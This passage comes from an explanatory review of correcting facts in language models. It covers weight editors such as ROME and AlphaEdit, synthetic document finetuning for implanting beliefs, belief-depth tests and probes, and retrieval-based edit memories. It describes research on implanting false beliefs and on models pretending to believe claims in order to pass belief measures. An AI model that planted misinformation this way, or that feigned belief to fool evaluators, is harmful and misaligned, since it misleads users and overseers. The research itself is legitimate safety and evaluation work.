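Much of the fall in scores for single edits came from models that kept generating text after they had answered. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In a smaller sample, ROME scored 78.3% when the test cut off the output at the right length and 55.6% when it did not. In many of these cases, the model had evidently learned the new answer but could not give it without extra text.

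The results for 1,000 edits, made one at a time, are much worse. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but its edits hardly ever took effect. MEMIT did better when it wrote all the facts at once, though its success rate stayed below 30%. The study did not include AlphaEdit or its successors. Most of the 2026 studies of those editors still score answers by their probabilities, so it is unclear how well those editors would do on this test.

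### Which facts are risky to edit

Some edits cause much wider damage than others. To find out why, Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. In one dataset, any two entities were equally likely to be linked. In the other, which is closer to real knowledge, a few entities had many links and most had few.

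After ROME edits, at least 99% of the facts that shared only a relation with the edited fact survived, but only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject did. In the more realistic dataset, editing better-connected subjects lowered the model's overall accuracy more, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because an edit that damages a fixed share of a subject's facts damages more facts when the subject has more of them. Edits that moved the subject's internal vector further also did more harm in the 6-layer and 12-layer models, but not in the 24-layer model trained on the realistic data.

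Facts about the edited subject were more likely to change if their relations were similar to the edited one. Facts whose answers had many close neighbours in the model's internal representation were also more vulnerable in five of the six models.

These models represented each name as a single token, and Takahashi and colleagues tested only ROME. In GPT-J, ROME does somewhat lower the specificity score, which covers other subjects with the same relation. The finding about the edited subject is easier to generalise because it matches the RippleEdits results, where ROME made LLaMA lose most of its other facts about popular subjects. Editing a fact about a celebrity is therefore likely to do more damage than editing one about an obscure company.

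### Predicting damage before an edit

A developer can list other facts about Norvik, but an edit may also affect facts with no apparent connection to the company. Wang and colleagues look for this damage with Graphical Impact Evaluation, which tests the facts whose internal representations are most similar to that of the edited fact, whether or not a database links them to it. They report severe effects on 16.51% of unrelated facts even with the best editor available to them. Their repair method, Selective Impact Revision, can be used only after the damage has occurred. It retrains the model on the facts that the edit changed most, and it reduced the damage by 54.75%.

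CLaRE, the measure by Baser and colleagues, gives a warning in advance. For each fact, it records the model's internal vector at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for facts. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors for two facts:

$$\text{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

A value near 1 means the model represents the two facts almost the same way, so an edit to one is likely to affect the other. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts for each model, edited one fact in each pair and measured the effect on the other. They repeated this with five editors. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the editors, with gradient similarity for comparison.

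| Model | Measured effect | CLaRE | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Shift in all output scores | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | Change in log-probability of the answer | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | Shift in all output scores | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| GPT-J | Change in log-probability of the answer | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | Shift in all output scores | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |
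| Llama 3 8B | Change in log-probability of the answer | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

CLaRE also needs less time and memory than gradient similarity. On Llama 3 8B, a comparison took 0.3 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory, while gradient similarity took 0.9 seconds and 92 gigabytes. The stored vector for one fact takes up about 16 kilobytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. This made it practical to compare all 11,427 facts in the collection with one another. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and most of its links were between different subjects.

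The correlations may be lower in ordinary use. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation, and a separate layer-by-layer analysis in their paper gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. CLaRE also predicts how much the output will change, not whether a correct answer will become wrong. It is most useful for choosing which facts to test or protect, though the researchers did not test whether protecting them makes an edit safer.

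### Planning propagation and preservation together

Huang and colleagues argue that an editor should not handle propagation and damage separately, because the same change to the weights causes both. Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, starts with a list of facts that should change with the edit and another of facts that should not. For each fact $i$ that should change, with key $k_i$ and new answer $o_i^*$, it looks for a value $v_i$. It chooses all the values together to minimise

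$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

The first term favours values that produce the right answers. The second penalises large changes, especially for a fact whose key is close to the key of something that should stay the same, and $d_i$ measures that closeness. The third keeps two values similar when their keys are similar, since one matrix cannot easily turn nearly identical keys into very different outputs. The weight $s_{ij}$ grows as the two keys get closer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties.

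The method rejects an edit if the planned values would not produce the right answer for the main fact or for more than one related fact. In the main experiment, it rejected 3.7% of requests.

On 839 popular edits from RippleEdits, Llama 3 8B then correctly answered 72.4% of questions about the edited subjects' other relations, compared with 58.7% with the next-best editor. It gave the edited fact itself correctly 96.2% of the time, slightly below AlphaEdit's 99.2%. When the method carried out every request instead of refusing some, the 72.4% fell to 66.5%, so refusals accounted for a little under half of the gain.

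Removing the penalty on large changes lowered the score for other relations from 72.4% to 56.1% but hardly affected logical generalisation. Removing the penalty that keeps values together mainly reduced propagation, lowering logical generalisation from 72.1% to 61.2%. The two penalties thus had largely separate effects, which weakens the argument that an editor has to optimise propagation and preservation together. The method also needs a good list of neighbouring facts. When the researchers checked 200 requests from each of three datasets, about 90% of the lists were free of errors and conflicts.

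### Undoing an edit

The safest way to undo a bad edit is to restore a saved copy of the weights. Caddeo and colleagues tested the alternative, a second edit that writes the old answer back. They made one edit to a fresh model, reversed it, and compared the model's behaviour at each stage.

With ROME and MEMIT, the reversal made the old answer more probable than the false one again in about 99% of cases or more, but it did not fully restore the rest of the model. In GPT-J, typical perplexity was slightly further from its original value after the reversal than after the edit, though both changes were well below 0.1%. The models that four ROME edits had wrecked were still wrecked after the reversal, and in two cases average perplexity rose further.

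The fine-tuning results show how a reversal can look better than it is. After the reversal, GPT-J's specificity rose from 10% to 99%, well above the 83% that Meng and colleagues had reported for the unedited model. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects share the edited fact's original answer, so if the fact is that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French, the neighbours are other French speakers. Writing "French" back too strongly could make the model favour "French" for them as well, and the test would count this as perfect preservation. Perplexity was typically 8% above its original value after the reversal, compared with 2% after the edit, which supports this explanation.

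Each trial involved only one edit and one reversal, so it is unknown whether a developer could use this method to undo an early edit after hundreds of later ones.

### A short checking procedure

The following procedure suits a single edit such as the one to Norvik. The sample sizes are rules of thumb, except for the 300 random facts, which have a statistical basis. If none of them changes, the true rate of damage is probably below 1%.

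1. Save a copy of the weights.
2. Collect facts that the model answers correctly before the edit. Include up to 100 about Norvik, Reyes and Berg, 50 about who runs other companies, the 100 with the highest CLaRE similarity to the edited fact, and 300 chosen at random. Leave out facts that ought to change, and make sure that most of the correct answers are neither Reyes nor Berg.
3. Ask every question in at least two formats before and after the edit, and let the model write until it stops. Count wrong appearances of "Tomas Berg" separately from other new errors.
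4. Compare perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences, along with scores on a few exams in subjects that matter to users. In Caddeo and colleagues' tests, at least 95% of ROME and MEMIT edits raised perplexity by less than 0.1%, so a rise of 1% is a reason to restore the saved weights and investigate.
5. If more edits follow, repeat the checks after each batch and retest the earlier edits, because gradual forgetting can begin long before the model collapses.

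## Teaching a correction through training documents

A direct edit gives a model a new answer without teaching it the related facts. It can make the model name Tomas Berg as Norvik's chief executive, but it doesn't teach the model that Dana Reyes left or that Berg now reports to the board. A developer can teach all of this by training the model on documents that describe the change. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), another language model writes thousands of these documents. Safety researchers developed SDF mainly to make models believe false things, for example to study how a model behaves in a situation that nobody can stage, so most of the evidence comes from implanting falsehoods rather than correcting them.

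### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a procedure with four steps.

1. The developer writes a "universe context", an account of several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. For Norvik, it would cover Reyes's departure, Berg's appointment and the fact that Reyes is still the founder.
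2. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them in full. It then criticises and revises each one.
3. The developer adds an equal number of ordinary web pages and puts a short marker at the start of each synthetic document.
4. The model trains on the mixture in the pretraining style, which means that it learns to predict each next token of a document instead of a reply to a user. The training skips the marker itself.

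To write the universe context, the developer has to answer questions that a one-sentence edit request leaves open, such as whether Reyes still works in the same building.

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens and cost about $80 per claim to generate. They trained the models with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. For one very implausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%, even with the same amount of training.

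### Consistency, variety and credibility

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that contained contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a language model fix one kind of fault at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with the universe context and stated its claims directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

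The apparent credibility of the source made almost no difference. Results were similar whether the researchers attributed the same claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. In the earlier work cited by Hase and colleagues, by contrast, models learned more from reliable sources. Credibility may have mattered little here because every document stating that Berg runs Norvik pushes the weights in much the same direction, whoever wrote it, while a document that contradicts the others pushes them back.

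To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. Paraphrases of the universe context alone were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim in other contexts. A developer whose only test was asking the model who runs Norvik would therefore not see the benefit of the extra variety.

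Language models don't produce variety easily. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, report that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the synthetic data they generated at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. To counter this, they listed names and phrases to avoid and added random names to the prompts.

### Measuring belief depth

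Belief depth is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge acquired in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues divide it into three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and direct challenge. Internal representation is whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles that for true statements.

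Researchers tested 24 false claims, implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the claims into four classes by how plausible each would be to the model.

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia dropped its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
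| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and used the best one. Claude also judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

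To test generality for the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. SDF and prompting usually produced answers that fitted the false claim, but both did worse on practical tasks involving egregious claims. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Models trained with SDF on English documents also gave similar answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, unlike models given the direct edits that Qin and colleagues tested. Some of the answers may have appeared in the training documents, because the universe contexts include consequences of the claims. This is less likely for the budget estimates than for the safety rules.

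**Robustness.** The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. This lowered belief only slightly after SDF, but substantially when the claim came from a system prompt. In another test, Claude spent four turns using contradictions to argue that the claim was false. Models trained with SDF usually kept asserting the claim and cited details from the universe context, while prompted models often abandoned it. For a genuine correction, this robustness would stop users from talking the model back into saying that Reyes runs Norvik.

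Egregiously false claims were the exception. After SDF, one model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text, so it had retained some of its earlier knowledge of gravity.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before its training cutoff. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways and told the model to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. The model's belief in the claims hardly changed with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Beyond 1,200 tokens, it mostly repeated itself. A model trained specifically to question its own assumptions might do better.

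**Internal representation.** The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate true from false general knowledge. After SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except when the claim was egregious. But it often gave the same result for prompted models, which stopped asserting their claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of deep belief.

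A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. The researchers trained new probes to find any difference between the falsehoods and genuine knowledge, then tested them on claims left out of the training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, though this does not prove that the model disbelieved them. They missed all the claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Part of the difference may have come from the style of the documents, which used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text.

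AlphaEdit's poor results show that it is unsuitable for teaching a detailed story, but they don't show that it would do equally badly on a single fact, such as who runs a company. The researchers had to break each universe context into many short statements to fit the subject-relation-object format, and long phrases blurred the keys that AlphaEdit uses. Writing more versions of each statement did not help. Shi's tests suggest that AlphaEdit can do much better when the question names the edited subject.

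### Belief or pretence

A model could also score well by pretending to believe the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a smaller replication in which the author trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. SDF broadly worked, but the unmodified model scored 100% on all four of the original belief measures when a system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. Two further stress tests hardly lowered that score.

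Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction and got different results. The pretending model did well on ordinary questions, but its score fell when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The result may depend on how each instruction is worded. Smith and colleagues add that SDF doesn't solve the general problem of finding out what a model believes, since researchers check an implanted belief with the same imperfect tests they use for any other. For a fact such as who a company's chief executive is, consistent answers may be enough. The distinction between believing and pretending matters more when the model could drop the pretence in a setting that nobody tested.

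### Do these results predict success at corrections?

SDF has a good chance of working for a replacement. A change of chief executive after the model's training cutoff resembles the easiest class of claims, because the fact that Berg runs Norvik now doesn't contradict the fact that Reyes ran it before. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probability the original model gave to a claim predicted success well, explaining around 60% of the variation on most measures. A developer can measure this probability before generating any documents.

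Correcting an old mistake is less certain to work. A true claim should fit better with the model's other knowledge, which ought to help. But the model may have learned the mistake from thousands of pages, and Hase and colleagues cite evidence that planting a falsehood is easier than correcting an error. In the stricter probe test, the probes generally classified the 20 implanted true claims as true, so SDF does not in itself make a claim's internal representation look false. The test did not measure whether the model used those claims in its decisions.

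Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, provide more direct evidence. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching models on the true capitals. Each model then played a game with eight city cards. A fixed program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fit the answers. In direct tests, the models trained on false capitals preferred them 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with those trained on the true capitals.

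Correcting the models with true statements then restored their direct answers but not their decisions. A developer who checked only the direct answers would have concluded that the correction had worked. The true statements were short and repetitive, so the varied documents used in SDF might have repaired more of the damage, but the experiment did not include them.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The actual figures were 183 people who faced legal action of various kinds and 24 whom police charged over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. After training on the misleading posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected versions and 1 after neutral text. The model could lose the number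 183 and still repeat the story. When the researchers gave the number as 24 but kept the misleading wording, the model still learned to claim that the arrests had happened. Correction documents therefore need to replace the whole misleading account, including its wording.

SDF is less suited to withdrawal, because it starts with a world in which some claim is true, and a withdrawal supplies no new claim. The developer could describe a world in which a magazine has retracted its profile of Reyes and nobody has announced who runs Norvik. But, like writing in "unknown" with a direct edit, this might only teach the model a new claim. Slocum and colleagues' scoring also could not detect a good withdrawal, because they would count an answer that supported neither side as ambiguous and discard it.

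### Training on denials

A more obvious way to withdraw a claim is to train the model on texts that deny it, but experiments suggest that this can teach the model the claim instead. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, stating that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of exactly which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model easily recognised the warning when asked directly whether it should trust the documents, but it apparently did not use this ability during training.

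These documents contained one denial followed by hundreds of words that treated the claim as true, so most of the training still consisted of predicting text that supported the claim. A document that denied the claim in every sentence might work better, but Qin and colleagues found that an edit can spread to the negated sentence, which gives some reason for doubt.

The wording of a denial also seems to matter. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, reports that in a small set of fine-tuning experiments, models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or quoting a credible expert who rejected it, lowered belief significantly. The post suggests that models have seen these framings more often in ordinary text.

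Slocum and colleagues found one framing that prevented belief completely. They trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claim. They attribute this to training having changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction in ordinary documents reduced belief but did not always prevent it.

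For a false accusation like the one against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, training on thousands of articles saying that he did not kill his children would be a risky correction, because they would repeatedly place his name next to the crime. A developer who has to use documents should first train the model on a small batch and check whether the accusation becomes more probable in answers to questions that don't mention it.

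### Belief in a fact stated in the prompt

SDF normally requires a new training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training a single model to believe whatever statement appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, mostly false, and put the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on false facts it had not seen in training.

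The main measure, the belief rate, counts an answer only if the model acts on the fact and never cites the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the model came close to models trained by SDF on each fact separately, except for events after its training cutoff.

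The trained model did less well when a user pushed back. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the figure to 55%, but ordinary SDF still did better.

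No experiment isolated the reason, but the model often seemed to treat the tagged fact as information that someone had given it. Its reasoning contained phrases such as "the provided facts state", especially for recent events. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the proportion of answers that acted on the fact reached about 0.9, but the proportion that did so without citing the prompt was at most 0.2. Rewarding a model for not mentioning the tag could hide this habit without making the belief deeper. Another likely reason is that the weights had never learned the fact. Ordinary SDF trains a model on thousands of supporting documents, which it can draw on in an argument, while this model had only one sentence to weigh against everything it already knew.

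This weakness was hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten at each layer. Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts, compared with 0.013 for the trained model. Yet the trained model gave up about half of its false facts under pressure, and before reinforcement learning, the lens reading for a fact barely correlated with whether the model defended it. A correction may therefore not hold even when the model shows no internal signs of disbelief.

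### Side effects

Training on thousands of documents about one subject can make a model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When they asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, one model mentioned treatments like Relyvrio. The web pages and the marker in the standard recipe reduce this problem. The marker signals when to talk about the subject, so the model can learn the claim without raising it everywhere. Even with both measures, models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

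Højmark and Scheurer had the opposite problem with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The models could recall an implanted claim when asked but did not use it in relevant tasks. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker, left out the web pages in some experiments, and wrote documents that matched the tasks more closely. A developer may therefore have to choose between a correction the model sometimes fails to use and one it mentions when nobody asked. For a correction about a private person, unwanted mentions could be worse than occasional failures to use the correction.

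The training also leaves traces inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that simple tools can identify the subject of the training from changes in a model's internal activity. In related tests by Slocum and colleagues, these changes appeared even when the models processed unrelated web text. Anyone with both the old and new versions of an open model could compare their activity to find out which subject a developer had tried to correct.

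Training on documents about invented things may also make a model worse at telling real things from made-up ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether made-up names, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were real. Across 25 copies, each trained with SDF on a single false fact, the average rose to 0.343, while confidence in real things stayed high. It is unknown whether documents about a true correction would have the same effect.

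General ability can suffer even when every document is true. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b ended in random tokens or stray web-like text, although Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures. Tian and Rizoiu trained one version of Qwen3.5 on false capitals and another on true capitals. On MMLU, a broad exam, the first scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the second. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the additional training, so a developer needs to run the same checks for damage after a truthful correction as after any other edit.

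## Correcting the answer without changing the weights

A developer can avoid the risks of editing and further training by leaving the weights alone and correcting what the model reads or what the user sees. The simplest way is to state the new fact in the prompt, for example "Tomas Berg is now chief executive of Norvik". In the RippleEdits tests, this did at least as well as ROME on every criterion. However, when challenged, models abandon a claim from a prompt more easily than one they learned from documents. A prompt also has limited room, so a developer can't include thousands of corrections with every question.

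An external memory can hold more corrections than fit in a prompt, because it stores them as sentences and supplies only the relevant ones for each question. Retrieval from an updated source, such as a search engine or a public database, works similarly, but the developer doesn't have to know in advance which facts have changed. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues that selecting knowledge for the prompt should replace weight editing, because edited models struggle with chained questions and repeated updates. An output filter is a cruder method that checks the request or the finished answer against a list and blocks anything that matches, without supplying a correct answer.

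Prompts, memories and retrieval therefore suit replacement. A memory entry can also withdraw a fact, for example "Nobody has confirmed who runs Norvik, so do not name anyone." Such an instruction is easier to write than an equivalent change to the weights.

### Answering a two-step question from a memory of edits

Zhong and colleagues introduced MeLLo in 2023 together with the MQuAKE benchmark, and later memory-based editing methods followed its general approach. Suppose the memory contains "The chief executive of Norvik is Tomas Berg", but the model would still most likely answer "Dana Reyes" from its weights alone. A user asks who runs the company that Reyes founded.

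1. The model splits off the first part of the question: which company did Dana Reyes found?
2. It answers from its own knowledge: Norvik.
3. A retriever, a program that compares texts by meaning, finds the stored edit closest to this sub-question. Here that is the sentence about Berg.
4. The model checks whether the edit conflicts with its answer. It doesn't, so "Norvik" stands.
5. The model asks the next sub-question, who Norvik's chief executive is, and answers "Dana Reyes".
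6. The retriever finds the same edit, which now does conflict. The system substitutes "Tomas Berg" and, with no steps left, returns that name.

In Shi's tests, AlphaEdit usually failed on questions like this one because the question doesn't mention the edited subject. Here the first answer adds Norvik's name to the text, so the retriever can find the edit.

The weakness is that every step relies on the one before. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives an example. The model is asked who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and answers Mozart. The retriever then returns an edit about the author of *The Little Prince*, and the model wrongly treats this as a conflict and replaces Mozart with Antoine de Saint-Exupéry. The next sub-question is then about Saint-Exupéry's country, and the system answers "France".

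An invented calculation shows how quickly such errors add up. If each step is right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer, a three-step question comes out right with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73%. With four steps it is 66%. Now suppose the system tries each step twice and can always recognise a correct attempt. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens 1% of the time, and three steps succeed 97% of the time. Real systems gain much less, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes and no checker is perfect.

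### RippleCOT and its successors

An early remedy was to show the model how to reason with a new fact. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put five worked examples before each question. Each example contained a new fact, a question that depends on it, the intermediate steps and the answer. In one, the new fact is that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and the steps lead from Dawkins to his British nationality. On MQuAKE's false edits, GPT-J scored 81.7% with these examples, 67.2% when it was given only "Imagine that" and the new fact, and 41.2% with MeLLo.

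These scores are generous because the test counted an edit as successful if the model answered any one of three rewordings correctly. The worked examples also came from MQuAKE itself, though examples written by GPT-4o did about as well. Elsewhere in the paper, MeLLo's score for the same model and benchmark is as low as 20.3%. On RippleEdits, RippleCOT scored 47.5% with GPT-J, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2%. The examples also helped stronger models less. GPT-4o scored 79.1% on MQuAKE when only told to think step by step, and 87.9% with RippleCOT.

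In one of the paper's smaller experiments, Zhao and colleagues changed the same fact twice in each of 200 cases, as happens when one president succeeds another. MeLLo's accuracy fell to 8.9% because its memory held two conflicting edits and the retriever had trouble finding the right one. When Berg leaves Norvik, the developer should therefore delete his entry as well as adding his successor's.

Guo and colleagues used Tree of Editing to address the accumulation of errors. At each step, the model proposes three sub-questions instead of one and answers each of them. The system retrieves the closest stored edit for each sub-question, scores each result by how much it helps answer the original question, and keeps the best two for the next step. Once it has enough complete paths, it takes the answer from the path with the highest average score.

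A small separate model, the observer, labels the stored edit and the language model's answer as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated. The language model isn't used for this step because such models tend to favour information that agrees with what they already encode. The system keeps the model's answer only if "unrelated" is the most probable label, and otherwise uses the edit.

With Llama 3 8B, Tree of Editing answered 53.1% of MQuAKE questions correctly, compared with 48.3% for the next-best method, RAE, and 30.4% for MeLLo. Allowing only one sub-question per step, which turns the tree into a chain, lowered the score to 42.0%. Keeping the tree but having Llama judge conflicts instead of the observer gave 38.1%. The observer judged 92.0% of conflicts correctly and Llama 78.5%, so accurate judging seems to matter at least as much as exploring several paths. If errors are independent, a judge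 that is right 92% of the time at each step would get three steps in a row right about 78% of the time.

The method still has clear weaknesses. Its accuracy dropped to 27.9% on longer versions of the questions. With GPT-4o it scored 60.8% on the standard questions, so a stronger model did not solve the problem. On a single processor, it took two to three times as long as the chain methods. RAE was far slower still because it queries Wikidata over the internet while answering.

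*EchoEdit*, which Shi, Huang and colleagues presented at the same conference, works out the consequences of an edit before answering. The system collects triples from an external database that lie within a few links of the edited fact, and adds related facts that the model recalls. A language model then writes a rule for what to keep, update, delete or add. In the paper's example, the starting triples wrongly give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, and the edit changes it to Hawaii. The rule replaces the birthplace, changes his nationality from Kenyan to American, adds that Hawaii is in the United States and drops his family relations as irrelevant. Birthplace alone does not determine nationality, so the rule relies on a plausible guess, and an equally plausible guess about someone else could be wrong.

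A planner trained on the output of a larger model splits each question into sub-questions. The system answers each sub-question twice, once from the revised triples and once with a language model that reads the edit. If the answers differ, a conflict detector chooses between them. If neither is valid, the planner replaces the sub-question, so an early mistake does not necessarily affect later answers. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. DecKER is an earlier answer-time method.

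| Test | AlphaEdit | MeLLo | DecKER | EchoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, false edits | 7.4 | 11.6 | 58.2 | 68.6 |
| MQuAKE, real changes over time | 43.6 | 58.9 | 81.7 | 89.4 |
| RippleEdits, popular | 8.2 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 53.1 |
| RippleEdits, random | 9.1 | 33.5 | 45.9 | 53.7 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, EchoEdit scored highest on three of the four tests and came a close second on the other. Removing the revised triples did the most harm, cutting its score on MQuAKE's false edits from 68.6% to 32.8%. Part of the triples' benefit may come from giving the model more information than other methods do. EchoEdit appears to draw them from Wikidata, also the source of the questions in both benchmarks, so it may look up links that the model has to recall with other methods. It would probably help less with facts about a company that has no entry in a public database.

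AlphaEdit's very low scores contrast with its far better results in Shi's tests, which edited one case at a time. Guo and colleagues attribute ROME's 4.0% in their comparison to the large number of edits, which destabilises the model. The evidence that an external memory works better is therefore strongest for developers with many corrections to make.

Newer systems still address the same two problems, fragile chains and sensitivity to wording. Li, Tian and colleagues argue in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* that a minor error at one step of a fixed retrieval sequence can derail the rest. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *EAIR* the highest strict accuracy in 11 of 12 MQuAKE settings, with answers that depend much less on how the question is phrased.

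### The old claim is still in the weights

A developer can easily undo an external correction by deleting its entry. External corrections cannot corrupt the weights, however many accumulate, but they can change answers that should stay the same if the retriever returns the wrong edit. On one set of unrelated questions, Llama's accuracy was 65.2% without edits and 61.4% with Tree of Editing.

The main limitation is that the model still has the old claim in its weights and will use it whenever it doesn't receive the correction. Tree of Editing keeps the model's own answer when the retrieved sentence is unrelated, which is right for facts that nobody has corrected. But if the memory contains an edit about Norvik and the retriever misses it, perhaps because the user called the company by a nickname, the same rule restores the old answer, Dana Reyes. Similarly, a filter that looks for a person's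 name may miss a misspelling or a description such as "the engineer who founded Norvik".

The correction also depends on the service that runs the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can attach a memory or filter to every request, but if it releases the weights, anyone can download and run them without either. Answer-time correction therefore can't serve as a method of removal. A memory could even make matters worse, because an entry with an instruction to conceal that Reyes runs Norvik would itself contain the secret.

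### False statements about real people

When a model makes a false claim about a living person, how to correct it can become a legal question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purposes of the processing. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when the processing was unlawful. In a database, the controller can meet these duties by changing or deleting a row.

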